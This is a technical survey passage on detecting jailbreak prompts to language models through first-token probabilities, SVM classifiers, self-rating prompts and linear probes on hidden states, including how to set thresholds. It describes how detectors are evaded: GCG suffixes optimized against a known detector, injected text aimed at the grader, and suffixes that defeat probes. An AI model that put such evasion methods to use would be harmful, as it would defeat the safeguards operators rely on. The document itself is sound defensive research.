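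#### An attacker who knows about FJD

Chen and colleagues also tested FJD on Vicuna-7B by giving the GCG search access to the model and having it optimize its suffixes with FJD in place. FJD's AUROC on these prompts was 0.476, slightly worse than chance. On Vicuna prompts with suffixes transferred from other models, its AUROC was 0.902 when the search ran on Llama-2 and 0.889 when it ran on Guanaco. The researchers conclude that FJD resists transferred attacks and suggest keeping the detector secret.

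The transferred suffixes are weak evidence for that. FJD detected them much better than it detected ordinary GCG attacks made directly for Vicuna-7B, on which its AUROC was only 0.725. A suffix tuned to another model's confidence may not fit the target model's, and an attacker who can query the target could keep adjusting the suffix.

### A classifier on five positions

A single number can't represent both the uncertain opening of one attack and the overconfident opening of another. Single Pass Detection (SPD), by Candogan and colleagues, gives a classifier more to work with. At each of the first five positions in the reply, it takes the 50 most probable tokens and computes the negative logarithm of each probability:

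h_i = −log p_i, for the 50 highest probabilities at position i

The probabilities come from a softmax over the whole vocabulary. Together the five lists make 250 numbers. If the model gives its first choice a probability of 0.96 and its second 0.02, the list of negative log probabilities starts with 0.04 and 3.91. With probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25, it starts with 0.80 and 1.39. Candogan and colleagues found that attacks tended to flatten the distribution, with several plausible openings instead of one or two.

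The features record how large the probabilities are but not which tokens they belong to. SPD therefore can't distinguish "Sorry" from "Sure", whereas MULI can because it has a weight for each token. In a test that supports this reading, Candogan and colleagues told Vicuna to begin its replies to benign prompts with "Sure, here is", the opening that GCG and AutoDAN aim for. Vicuna did so 96.5% of the time, and SPD's false-positive rate fell from 11.8% to 0.5%. A harmless request for a fixed opening makes the first tokens of the reply highly probable, and the classifier had learned to associate attacks with a different pattern of probabilities.

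The classifier is a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial kernel. It compares a new prompt's features H with those of stored training examples H_t:

f(H) = Σ α_t y_t exp(−γ ‖H − H_t‖²) + b

Here y_t is +1 for an attack and −1 for a benign prompt, and training sets the weights α_t and the constant b. Each stored example moves the score towards its own class, with less effect the further it is from H. Because the boundary can curve, the SVM can learn to treat both very flat and unusually sharp distributions as suspicious. When used as a baseline, SPD should output f(H), not just its sign, so that a researcher can set the threshold for a chosen false-positive rate.

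For Vicuna-13B, the training set had 590 successful attacks, nearly all from GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, and 400 benign prompts, half from AlpacaEval and half from QNLI, a set of factual questions. The test set had 875 further attacks and 2,400 benign prompts from the same sources. For Llama-2, the training set had 200 attacks, all from GCG and AutoDAN.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | PAP | Benign, AlpacaEval | Benign, QNLI |
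| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.8% | 100% | – | – | 0.25% | 0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 99.0% | 95.8% | 79.3% | 84.0% | 12.5% | 11.7% |

The attack columns show the share of attacks that SPD caught, and the benign columns show the share of benign prompts it wrongly flagged. Every attack in the test had succeeded, so these results address the worry about refusal scores by showing that the first few tokens do carry information about successful jailbreaks.

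Candogan and colleagues summarize SPD as catching over 93% of attacks with a false-positive rate under 12%, based on its results on Vicuna (93.7% and 11.8%). If a service received a million prompts, 1,000 of them jailbreaks, a detector with these rates would catch 937 jailbreaks and flag about 118,000 harmless prompts, so roughly one flag in 127 would be correct. No operator could block prompts on that basis, and a second check on the flagged prompts would have to process about an eighth of all traffic. The same method would be usable on Llama-2 if the benign test prompts resembled real traffic.

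A detector trained on some kinds of harmless prompts may wrongly flag others. When Candogan and colleagues tested SPD on programming tasks from a dataset that wasn't in its training data, it flagged 0.2% of them on Llama-2 but 67.6% on Vicuna. Its SVM had been trained on everyday instructions and factual questions, and had apparently learned little about how Vicuna begins an answer about code. Adding 200 of the programming tasks to the training data reduced the Vicuna figure to 8.6%.

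Unseen attack families are harder still. The next table shows the share of attacks caught on Vicuna when SPD trains on one family only.

| Trained on | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 98.0% | 0% | 5.3% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| PAIR | 34.0% | 13.3% | 82.7% |

Candogan and colleagues conclude that SPD needs training examples of a similar type of attack, though not of the same attack. Training on PAIR also caught 84% of PAP prompts, and in both attacks another language model writes the text. They don't consider this requirement a major drawback, since retraining takes seconds. Retraining helps with attacks the operator already knows about, but the zeros in the table suggest that SPD recognizes traces of particular methods rather than a general sign of a jailbreak. The radial kernel probably contributes, because a prompt far from every training example gets a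 score close to the constant b.

SPD needs very few training examples when the model is well defended. With a single attack from each family in the training data, it caught 96.6% of attacks on Llama-2 and flagged 0.3% of benign prompts. On Vicuna, it caught 76.3% of attacks and flagged 23.1% of benign prompts.

Candogan and colleagues also tried to build an attack that would leave the model's output probabilities looking normal. They added a penalty to the GCG search for moving the output distribution away from the benign average. Ordinary GCG usually succeeded on Llama-2 within 20 to 300 steps, but the penalized search never succeeded within 500. This fits the idea that jailbreaking a well-trained model conflicts with keeping its output distribution normal. The test is narrow, though, because an attacker only has to land on the benign side of the SVM's boundary, and the penalized search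 wasn't designed to do that.

### Asking the model for a rating

SelfGrader reads the first reply token too, but the reply is to a different question. It puts the user's prompt inside an instruction to rate how malicious the prompt is from 0 to 100, and then looks at the logits of the 101 tokens for those numbers. With a softmax over these tokens alone, q_j is the probability of the rating j, and the score is the average rating:

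s = Σ j · q_j, for j from 0 to 100

The average uses information that the written answer loses. If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the rating 40 and 0.4 to the rating 70, it will most likely write "40", but the average is 52.

A second instruction asks how benign the prompt is. Zhang and colleagues reverse that scale and take the mean of the two:

score = ½ · s_malicious + ½ · (100 − s_benign)

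A prompt with a maliciousness of 80 and a benignness of 30 scores 75, above the default threshold of 50. To reduce noise, the method keeps only the 20 most probable ratings in each distribution. Both instructions also include example prompts with suitable ratings, covering the main kinds of harm and different degrees of severity.

This partly avoids the refusal score's problem, because an attack tuned to make the model begin with "Sure" will not necessarily lower a rating. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SelfGrader caught an average of 97.5% of the attacks across six groups and flagged 1.9% of benign prompts. It caught at least 98% in five of the groups but only 88% of the prompts from MultiJail, a multilingual collection. The benign prompts included code, look-alike requests from OR-Bench, and school mathematics, which might have confused a detector that works with numbers.

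Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributes.

| Version | Attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 97.5% | 1.9% |
| Without worked examples | 29.7% | 0.7% |
| Maliciousness rating only | 98.8% | 29.3% |
| Benignness rating only | 51.5% | 0.2% |

They conclude that the examples are crucial and that the two ratings complement each other. However, these numbers depend both on how well each version separates attacks from benign prompts and on how high its ratings are overall. If all four versions use the default threshold of 50, as seems likely, removing the examples may only have lowered every rating, so that fewer attacks and fewer benign prompts exceeded the threshold. The maliciousness rating alone catches slightly more attacks than the complete method and might do nearly as well overall with a higher threshold. Comparing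 the versions at the same false-positive rate, with a separate threshold for each, would settle the question.

The number of possible ratings matters less. SelfGrader missed 11.1% of attacks with only two ratings, 0 and 1, compared with 2.5% with 101 ratings and 2.2% with 1,000. Each rating must be a single token, so a scale from 0 to 9 is safer for models whose tokenizers split numbers into digits. On a longer scale, a first token of "1" from such a model could be the start of 1, 15 or 100.

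SelfGrader needs no training in the usual sense, but someone has to write the examples, and the model has to process two long instructions in addition to the user's prompt. This makes it closer to a guard model than to a detector that uses a by-product of the reply. The prompt being checked can also contain text addressed to the grader, and when Zhang and colleagues tested such prompts, 5.3% got through.

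### Getting the measurement right

All these detectors depend on reading the probabilities at the right position. If a program leaves out the chat template, the model treats the prompt as unfinished text and predicts the user's next word. If it leaves out only the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model predicts that marker. Some models also begin their replies with a space or line break as a separate token, so the second token is the informative one. These mistakes cause no error message, and the scores still look like probabilities. Printing the ten most likely first tokens for a few harmful and benign prompts is a quick way to catch them.

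The system prompt is part of the input too. One bland sentence changed the AUROC of first-token confidence on Vicuna-7B from 0.162 to 0.786, so an operator's instructions could plausibly change it by a similar amount. A fair test uses the real service's system prompt, and the operator has to recalibrate the threshold whenever that prompt changes. For the same reason, a new detector and its first-token baseline should receive the same context.

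Commercial services often reveal only part of the distribution. Candogan and colleagues could see only the five most likely tokens at each position for the GPT models they tested, so they used a version of SPD with five values at each of 25 positions. It caught 87.2% of attacks on GPT-3.5, 85.0% on GPT-4 and 91.2% on GPT-4o mini, with false-positive rates between 9.5% and 13.3%. The GPT-4 result comes from only 40 attacks. This version also needs 25 tokens of the reply before it can decide.

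A refusal score can be uncertain when only five tokens are visible. If their total probability is 0.93 and none of them is a refusal, the true refusal probability may be anything from 0 to 0.07. In the invented table, that range covers both successful attacks and one of the two benign prompts. For FJD, the most likely token is always visible, but rescaling by temperature means raising every token's probability to the power 1/τ and dividing by the new total, so five tokens give only an approximation. If a provider returns no probabilities, these detectors can't be built for its models, although SelfGrader can use a separate open model as the grader.

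Some services let the developer supply the first words of the reply. The first token that the model generates then continues those words, so its probabilities no longer show how the model would have begun. The detector has to be set up to read the model's prediction just before the supplied words instead. This takes no extra run, because the model makes a prediction at every position. SPD has a further problem because it also uses later positions, where the supplied words replace the model's own.

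First-token detectors have a more basic problem with models that reason before they answer. The first token begins the reasoning, which may open the same way for every prompt, and the answer starts only after an end-of-reasoning marker. A detector could read the first token after that marker, but by then the model has done most of the computation that an early check was meant to avoid. The token distribution at that point also depends on the reasoning before it, so the same prompt could get different scores on different runs. Chen and colleagues and Candogan and colleagues tested models that answer directly, so their results provide little evidence about this case. Training that rewards safe partial answers over flat refusals may weaken the signal further. A report that includes a first-token baseline for a reasoning model should state which position the detector reads, and the refusal list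 should be rebuilt or the classifier retrained on that model's own replies.

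## Training a linear probe on hidden states

A first-token detector depends on the opening word of the reply, and an attack can succeed by changing that word. A linear probe classifies the model's hidden states, which may still hold information about a harmful request when the model is about to comply. The probe needs labelled training examples, so its results depend on that data as much as on the method.

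### From a hidden state to a score

Let h be the hidden state of one token at one layer, w a list of weights of the same length, and b a constant. The probe computes

z = w · h + b

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The dot product w · h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight in w. The sigmoid function σ turns z into a number between 0 and 1, which is logistic regression's estimate of the probability that the prompt is a jailbreak.

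Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers and training had produced w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1. A prompt with h = (2, 1) gets z = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p = 0.82. A prompt with h = (0.5, 1.5) gets z = −1 and p = 0.27. The points with p = 0.5 form the line 1.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ = 1. Adding (1, 3) to a hidden state doesn't change its score, because 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = 0. In a real model the line becomes a flat surface in 4,096 dimensions, but the score still depends only on position along a single direction.

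Since z is the log-odds of p, it is the safer of the two to store, as with the first-token scores.

Training looks for the w and b that minimize

Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i z_i)) + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

where y_i is +1 for a jailbreak and −1 for a benign prompt. The first prompt in the example adds 0.20 to the sum if it is a jailbreak and 1.70 if it is benign. The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets how strongly.

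### Labels and training prompts

The labels determine what the probe detects. If the positives are jailbreak prompts and the negatives are benign prompts, the probe can use signs of either the harmful request or the attack. A probe trained on plain harmful requests needs no attack data, but it detects jailbreaks only if the hidden states still show signs of harm when the request is disguised. Kirch and colleagues trained probes on successful and failed attacks, so their probes predict whether an attack will succeed.

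A probe trained on jailbreaks is the natural baseline for a new detector that also learns from them, and a probe trained without jailbreaks is the natural baseline for a detector that doesn't. Anyone training a probe on jailbreaks has to decide how to treat plain harmful requests. Labelling them as positives pushes the probe towards detecting harmful content, while labelling them as negatives pushes it towards detecting the form of the attack. If they are left out, it is hard to predict which of the two the probe will use.

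The negatives should include long documents, code and harmless prompts that look harmful, as well as ordinary questions. The ratio of positives to negatives matters less, because doubling the number of negatives mostly shifts the bias b, and choosing the threshold on a calibration set undoes that shift.

### Which layer

Studies differ on which layer is best. *False Sense of Security* trained probes on one benign and one harmful dataset, then tested them on AdvBench. The table shows the share of AdvBench's plain harmful requests that the probes caught.

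| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 24.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

On new prompts from the training datasets, accuracy was at least 94% at the first layer and above 99% at the middle and last layers. Testing only on those datasets would therefore have shown little difference between the last two, and would not have shown how badly the probes at all three layers did on AdvBench.

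*Alert* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states of benign, plain harmful and jailbreak prompts in Llama-3-8B and found the largest differences at the third and fourth layers. Kirch and colleagues found that probe accuracy rose slightly with depth. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues) could hardly separate the two classes at the embedding layer of Qwen3-4B but separated them well one layer later. The poor result at the embedding layer is probably trivial, because a prompt's last token has no information about the words before it until the first attention step. The good result right after that step suggests that the task was easy to solve from vocabulary.

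The same study found no layer that worked well against every change to a harmful prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, adding text before the request reduced detection mostly in deep layers, while adding text after it reduced detection mostly in intermediate layers. The best layer therefore depends on the model and the attack, so a baseline that uses a layer copied from another paper may be much weaker than it should be.

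### Last token or average

Most of these probes read the hidden state of the last token, which can draw on the whole prompt. The alternative is to average the hidden states of all tokens. Liu and colleagues found that averaging diluted the signal, which they describe as concentrated near the point where the reply begins. Averaging also dilutes the signal in whole-prompt perplexity.

An average over tokens can be useful if it gives more weight to the right ones. Lin and colleagues compute the average feature vectors of the benign and harmful training prompts, then give less weight to tokens far from these two averages. This reduces the influence of odd tokens in an attack template. In a test on Llama-3, the weighting raised their detector's accuracy on AutoDAN from 93.8% to 97.6%.

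The last token is the simpler default, but it can mean the final token of either the user's prompt or the chat template. A probe trained at one position may not work at the other.

### Scaling and regularization

Some of the numbers in a hidden state vary far more than others. Standardizing subtracts each number's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both calculated on the training prompts. Without this step, the penalty on large weights affects the numbers unequally. A number that varies a tenth as much as another needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect on the score, and the penalty on that weight is a hundred times larger.

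Scaling also matters when a probe combines layers. In their main experiments, Kirch and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all layers. Hidden states usually have larger norms in later layers, so these layers can dominate such an average.

The penalty is necessary because a linear probe has so many weights. With 4,096 weights and a constant, it can normally separate any 4,097 training prompts without error, even if the labels are random. Perfect accuracy on a few thousand training prompts is therefore no evidence that the probe has learned a real pattern. Without the penalty, the training loss on such data also has no minimum, because scaling up weights that separate the prompts always reduces it further. The developer has to try several values of λ, usually a factor of ten apart, and choose between them using data the probe wasn't trained on.

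### Choosing the layer without using the test attacks

A developer who tries 32 layers and reports the best test result has used the test attacks for training. A random validation split doesn't solve the problem, because it contains the same attack families as the training data and favours layers that recognize those families. Nested cross-validation avoids both mistakes:

1. Set aside one attack family for testing, along with the requests and benign prompts that belong to the test.
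2. Leave out one of the remaining families. Train a probe on the others for every combination of layer and λ, and measure it on the family left out. Repeat for each remaining family.
3. Choose the layer and λ with the best average result.
4. Retrain with that choice on all the remaining families, and score the test family once.
5. Start again with the next test family.

With twelve families, 32 layers and five values of λ, this requires fitting about 21,000 small regressions. The language model needs to process each prompt only once. Saving one hidden state per layer at 16-bit precision takes 0.26 megabytes per prompt in a model like Llama-2-7B, or 2.6 gigabytes for 10,000 prompts.

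A test attack can easily influence a detector's design by accident. Lin and colleagues never train their detector on jailbreaks, but they chose the fourth layer after an analysis that included AutoDAN prompts, and AutoDAN is one of their three test attacks. The other two attacks are fairer tests of that choice.

### Logistic regression or the difference of means

An even simpler way to find a direction is to average the hidden states of the jailbreaks and those of the benign prompts, and use the difference between the two averages as w. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction this way. The method has no λ to tune and can't fit random labels nearly as well as logistic regression.

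The difference of means ignores how much each number varies within a class. Suppose again that hidden states have two numbers, and that both are higher by 1 on average for jailbreaks. Within each class, the first has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second, which might track prompt length, has a standard deviation of 3. If the numbers are independent and follow bell curves, the difference of means weights them equally and has an AUROC of 0.68. Logistic regression with enough data gives the first number 36 times the weight of the second and reaches 0.92. Standardizing first would also raise the difference of means to 0.92, but it wouldn't correct for numbers that vary together, as many in a hidden state do.

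Both belong in a comparison, since the second takes only a few lines of code. If logistic regression does better than the other on familiar attacks but worse on unfamiliar ones, it has probably fitted details specific to the attack families it was trained on.

A more flexible classifier is unlikely to fix a probe trained on poor data. *False Sense of Security* compared logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a small neural network on Gemma-3-4B. All three were 99.0% accurate on data similar to their training data but wrongly flagged at least 70% of the harmless versions of harmful requests.

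### Reading the prompt or the reply

The same formula works on the hidden states of the reply. A reply probe scores each token as the model writes it and combines the scores, for example as a running average or a maximum. It can catch an attack with a harmless-looking prompt if the reply looks harmful, and it is better suited to detecting whether an attack succeeded. It needs different labels, because a jailbreak that the model refuses now counts as a negative example.

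A prompt probe can stop a request before the model writes anything, while a reply probe needs part of the reply. Taking the maximum probe score over many tokens also raises the false-positive rate on long replies, as it does with windowed perplexity. Kirch and colleagues, Lin and colleagues and *False Sense of Security* trained on prompts alone, so their results don't show how much the reply would add. A prompt-only detector should be compared with a prompt probe, and a detector that uses the reply should be compared with both probes.

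### Known and unknown attack methods

Kirch and colleagues report 10,800 jailbreak attempts in their dataset, although 35 attack methods and 300 requests give 10,500. The extra 300 could be one more version of each request. The team used five chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and HarmBench's classifier determined which attempts had succeeded.

For each model, they used equal numbers of successful and failed jailbreak prompts and trained on 80% of them. All the attack methods appeared in both the training and test data. They compared logistic regression, a neural network with eight hidden units, and a two-layer transformer. The probes predicted success with more than 80% accuracy on both Llama models and Mistral, and at least 70% on Qwen and Gemma. Guessing would give 50% on each model.

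Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attack methods and left one at a time out of the training data. Mean accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, often worse than guessing, and only a few probes exceeded 80%. Mistral, which had no safety fine-tuning, was the exception. Nonlinear probes didn't solve the problem, although they transferred better between layers. They also changed the model's behaviour more when used to alter its hidden states during generation, at best nearly doubling the attack success rate. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different internal features.

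Too little training data may explain part of the drop. On the 3B Llama model, no method succeeded more than 14% of the time, so 10,500 attempts contain at most 1,470 successes. A balanced dataset then has at most 2,940 prompts, of which 2,352 are for training. Because the model's hidden states have 3,072 dimensions, more than the number of training prompts, a linear probe could fit the training set perfectly whatever the labels were.

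Predicting which jailbreak attempts succeed is also harder than separating jailbreaks from benign prompts, which is what a detector has to do. A successful role-play and a failed one may differ only in some detail, and that detail may well be specific to the attack method. Telling either role-play from a soup recipe could be much easier, even when the attack is unfamiliar. The study is good evidence that no single direction predicts attack success, but it doesn't establish the TPR of a probe trained for detection.

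### A test with two harmless corpora

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) applied their probes to two collections of harmless prompts to test whether the probes had learned to recognize a prompt's source. A probe that responds only to harm should be unable to tell the two collections apart, so its AUROC should be near 0.5.

One probe was trained on an early layer of Vicuna-7B and another on a middle layer. The harmful and benign requests in the first row come from JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful requests with benign ones on similar subjects.

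| What the probe had to separate | Early layer | Middle layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful from benign requests | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| One harmless corpus from another | 0.866 | 0.792 |

The early probe separated two kinds of harmless text better than it detected harm, and Alotaibi and Ahmed call it substantially a topic detector. The middle probe did detect harm in undisguised requests, but its AUROC of 0.792 on the harmless corpora shows that it had also picked up the source or subject. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of general instructions, it flagged 89% of the plain harmful requests and also 26% of their benign counterparts.

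The test takes little extra work because it reuses a trained probe and needs no new labels. An AUROC far below 0.5 is as much of a warning as one far above it, since the choice of which corpus to treat as the positive class is arbitrary. If one corpus contains many questions about weapons or poisons, a probe that detects apparent harm will separate the two by content rather than by source. Two collections of everyday requests from different sources make a cleaner test.

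Alotaibi and Ahmed also appended the same suffix to every harmful request. Detection by the middle probe fell from 89% to 22% on Vicuna, but only from 94% to 93% on Llama-2, for which they had trained a new probe. A probe's result on one model therefore does not reliably predict its result on another. The middle probe on Vicuna detected none of the prompts that an attacker had optimized to evade it.

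### Harmful requests from a new source

A badly placed threshold is unlikely to explain the large drop between familiar and unfamiliar datasets in *False Sense of Security*, given the study's results on Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions that was also absent from training. The table shows the share of each unfamiliar dataset that the Llama-3.1 probes flagged after training on one of two harmful datasets.

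| Model | Harmful training data | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) | Dolly (harmless) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | BeaverTails | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| 70B | BeaverTails | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.5% | 0.4% | 5.4% |

In the last row, the probe flagged harmless instructions from Dolly more than ten times as often as harmful requests. Lowering its threshold would catch more harmful requests but also flag more harmless instructions. Using a larger model didn't help either.

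The study found nearly the same pattern in models without instruction or safety training. Probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B caught 46.7% of AdvBench, compared with 41.7% for the chat version. Safety training therefore did not create the signal these probes detected. That agrees with the study's naive Bayes comparison, in which word counts did almost as well as hidden states.

However, when *False Sense of Security* asked the chat models directly whether a request was safe, they correctly classified between 96.5% and 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench requests and at least 99.8% of the harmless instructions. The comparison with the probes isn't quite fair, because the harmless instructions were easy and this test left out the look-alike questions of XSTest. But the results do suggest that the probes were limited more by their training data than by the information about harm in the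 models.

### Two favourable results

Liu and colleagues built a detector called Sentinel from probes on several layers. They trained a small neural network on each layer, discarded layers with a low AUROC, and then dropped layers that responded to altered harmful prompts in nearly the same way as one already chosen. A final classifier takes the hidden states from the remaining layers together as input. For Qwen2.5-7B, these were layers 1, 3, 6, 8, 14 and 20. They describe the final classifier as logistic regression in one place and as a neural network with 100 hidden units in another, so anyone reproducing Sentinel should try both.

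The training data consisted of 1,000 prompts derived from explicit images and 1,000 descriptions of home scenes that a language model wrote in a matching style. The table shows accuracy on four other datasets.

| Test data | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SneakyPrompt, disguised requests for explicit images | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| I2P, requests for violent, hateful or explicit images | 97.0% | 88.0% |
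| MMA, requests altered to pass an image filter | 97.3% | 95.9% |
| Labelled, tweets and harmful instructions | 83.9% | 83.7% |

The first three datasets resemble the training data in subject and style. On the fourth, the reported AUROCs were 0.723 and 0.751, so Sentinel generalized better to new ways of requesting forbidden images than to other kinds of harm.

These figures don't give a false-positive rate. For SneakyPrompt and I2P, the reported AUROC equals the accuracy to three decimals, as it would if it were calculated from yes-or-no verdicts on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts. If so, the smaller model's false-positive rate and miss rate on SneakyPrompt add up to 10.4%, and its false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0 to 10.4%. Liu and colleagues do plot the true-positive rate at false-positive rates of 0.1% and 1% for individual layers of Qwen3-4B, which is a better basis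 for comparison.

#### Alert and its false-positive rate

Lin and colleagues study what they call zero-shot jailbreak detection, in which the detector is trained on benign and plain harmful prompts, and jailbreaks appear only in the test set. For every harmful request, a language model wrote a benign one with the same structure and tone, such as a question about making a chair instead of a bomb.

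Each layer of the language model contains a small neural network that computes two sets of features from its input and multiplies them together. Lin and colleagues' detector, Alert, reads both sets before the multiplication instead of reading ordinary hidden states. They argue that the product weakens signals of harm, because a feature that responds strongly in one set usually doesn't in the other. They tested the parts of the method on Llama-3 with AdvBench requests. Despite its name, the Adaptive attack in the table targets the language model, not Alert. CodeChameleon disguises requests as programming tasks.

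| Features | AutoDAN | Adaptive | CodeChameleon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden states, layer 1 | 48.6% | 55.8% | 75.5% |
| Hidden states, layer 4 | 49.0% | 64.9% | 93.8% |
| Features before multiplication, layer 4 | 93.8% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| The same, with weighted tokens | 97.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The classifier's 49.0% on AutoDAN comes with an F1 score of zero. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is zero only when a detector catches no attacks. The classifier called nearly every prompt benign, which could mean that AutoDAN prompts scored no higher than benign ones or only that they fell below the default threshold. The 49.0% therefore doesn't prove that ordinary hidden states are useless against AutoDAN. An AUROC would distinguish the two explanations because it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

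We can work out Alert's false-positive rate from the same two metrics. On XSTest with Llama-3, for example, an accuracy of 96.20% and an F1 of 96.38% fit a test set of 40 jailbreaks and 39 benign prompts, with no missed jailbreaks and three false alarms. The table gives the rates that best fit the published results.

| Source of the requests | Llama-3 | Vicuna | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
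| AdvBench | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| XSTest | 8% | 28% | 3% |
| StrongREJECT | 11% | 11% | 11% |

Alert caught nearly all the jailbreaks in most of these tests, but at false-positive rates well above what a public service could accept. The benign twins are deliberately difficult, so the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic is probably lower. Some twins may also be worth flagging. A second language model classified only 91% to 97% of the twins as benign, although Lin and colleagues judged most of its flags overcautious.

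This comparison put the competing detectors at a disadvantage. FJD, the first-token method of Chen and colleagues, flags a prompt when the model has low confidence in the first token of its response, but Lin and colleagues chose its threshold using plain harmful requests. A model that refuses such a request is often very confident in its first token, so the scores of these requests are a poor guide to the scores of jailbreaks. FJD's average accuracy of 51% on Vicuna may therefore be due as much to the threshold as to the signal. Choosing every threshold on benign prompts would have avoided this problem and kept the comparison zero-shot.

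### Why the results disagree

The studies changed different things between training and testing.

| Study | Positives in training | Negatives in training | Main change in the test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *False Sense of Security* | Plain harmful requests from one dataset | General instructions | Source of the harmful requests | 0% to 43% caught |
| Kirch and colleagues | Successful attacks | Failed attacks | Attack method | Mean accuracy mostly below 70% |
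| Liu and colleagues | Prompts for explicit images | Home scenes in a matching style | Dataset, often still image prompts | 84% to 97% accuracy |
| Lin and colleagues | Plain harmful requests | Benign twins | Attack method | 68% to 99% accuracy |

The results of *False Sense of Security* and Alert differ most sharply, but they contradict each other less than they seem to because the studies tested different things. *False Sense of Security* tested undisguised requests from a new source. Alert added unfamiliar disguises but probably kept the same source, since the sizes of its test sets match a fifth of each benchmark. A probe could pass one test and fail the other. Neither study tested new requests and new attacks together, which a detector faces in practice.

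The choice of harmless training examples probably matters even more. Both studies made harmless versions of harmful requests, but *False Sense of Security* used them only for testing and trained on general instructions instead, so its probes learned to separate the classes by phrasing. Alert trained on the harmless versions, so phrasing was of little help and it had to use something closer to the content. This explanation would be easy to test by training an ordinary linear probe on Alert's data. Until someone does, we can't tell how much of Alert's advantage comes from its unusual features and how much from its training data.

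Kirch and colleagues' result addresses a different question because their negative examples were also harmful. The explanation for Alert's results also fits Sentinel's, because Sentinel used matched negatives and was tested on data close to its training data.

### A probe that another team can reproduce

"We trained a linear probe" could describe hundreds of different detectors, so the table lists the minimum details a paper should report. It also gives defaults for a probe trained on hidden states from the prompt.

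| Item | What to state | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Exact version, numerical precision, chat template and system prompt | The protected model as users meet it |
| Hidden state | Layer numbering, token position, and whether normalization comes first | Output of each layer at the last template marker |
| Positives | Attack families, number of distinct requests, and treatment of plain harmful requests | Every jailbreak, successful or not |
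| Negatives | Sources and lengths | Ordinary traffic, long documents, code and benign twins |
| Split | Rule for grouping prompts | No shared request or template between training and test |
| Scaling | Data used for means and standard deviations | Training prompts only |
| Classifier | Loss, penalty and values of λ tried | Logistic regression with a squared penalty, plus the difference of means |
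| Choice of layer and λ | Data and metric | Nested cross-validation by attack family |
| Score | Quantity and threshold rule | z, with a threshold from separate benign prompts |
| Checks | Results on the same splits | Each unseen family, two harmless corpora, and a word-count classifier |

If a new detector is trained without jailbreaks, the probe should be too. The positive examples are then plain harmful requests, and cross-validation holds out whole sources of requests instead of attack families.

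The trained probe is small enough to publish in full. For a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the weights, means, standard deviations and constant take about 50 kilobytes. Another team can use these, along with a list of the prompts in each split and their scores, to check the probe before retraining it. Small differences in the scores are normal because the way a program batches prompts affects rounding. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 6.3% of replies changed between runs for this reason, even though the model always chose the most likely token.

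## Setting thresholds and reporting detection at the same false-positive rate

A probe's log-odds and a prompt's perplexity are on different scales. We can compare two detectors' true-positive rates only if both wrongly flag the same share of benign prompts, and many published comparisons don't meet this condition.

### How studies have set their thresholds

Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request, a rule that doesn't limit false alarms. *SafeAligner* (2024) used the same rule for its perplexity baseline, with GPT-2 as the scoring model.

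Alon and Kamfonas chose the threshold with the best F2 score, but F2 depends on how common attacks are in the data. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of benign prompts. Its F2 score is 0.92 if half of all prompts are attacks, 0.76 if 1% are, and 0.30 if 0.1% are. The best threshold changes too, because false alarms lower the score more when attacks are rarer.

Other comparisons use no threshold. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares its detector, MTK, with seven others on four models and ten attacks. The main table gives only AUROCs. MTK had the highest in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack, but the table doesn't show how many attack prompts MTK would catch at an acceptable FPR.

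*SALLIE* (2026), another detector study, ran one of its baselines at the default threshold from the baseline's original paper, without recalibrating it on the new data. If such a baseline catches few attacks, the threshold may be the reason rather than the score.

### One calibration set and one rule

Tehabsim and colleagues use a rule that works for any detector. Let C be a calibration set of benign prompts, s(x) the detector's score for prompt x, and α the FPR budget, such as 1%. The threshold is

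τ = Q_{1−α}( s(x) for all x in C )

where Q_{1−α} is the quantile that a share α of the calibration scores reach or exceed. The detector flags a prompt if s(x) > τ. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a budget of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

The researcher calibrates every detector on the same prompts to the same target false-positive rate (FPR), which gives each detector its own threshold. The researcher then applies each threshold to a separate set of benign prompts and reports the share that the detector flags, called the realized FPR. This has to be measured on separate prompts because the thresholds were chosen to make the FPR on the calibration prompts match the target.

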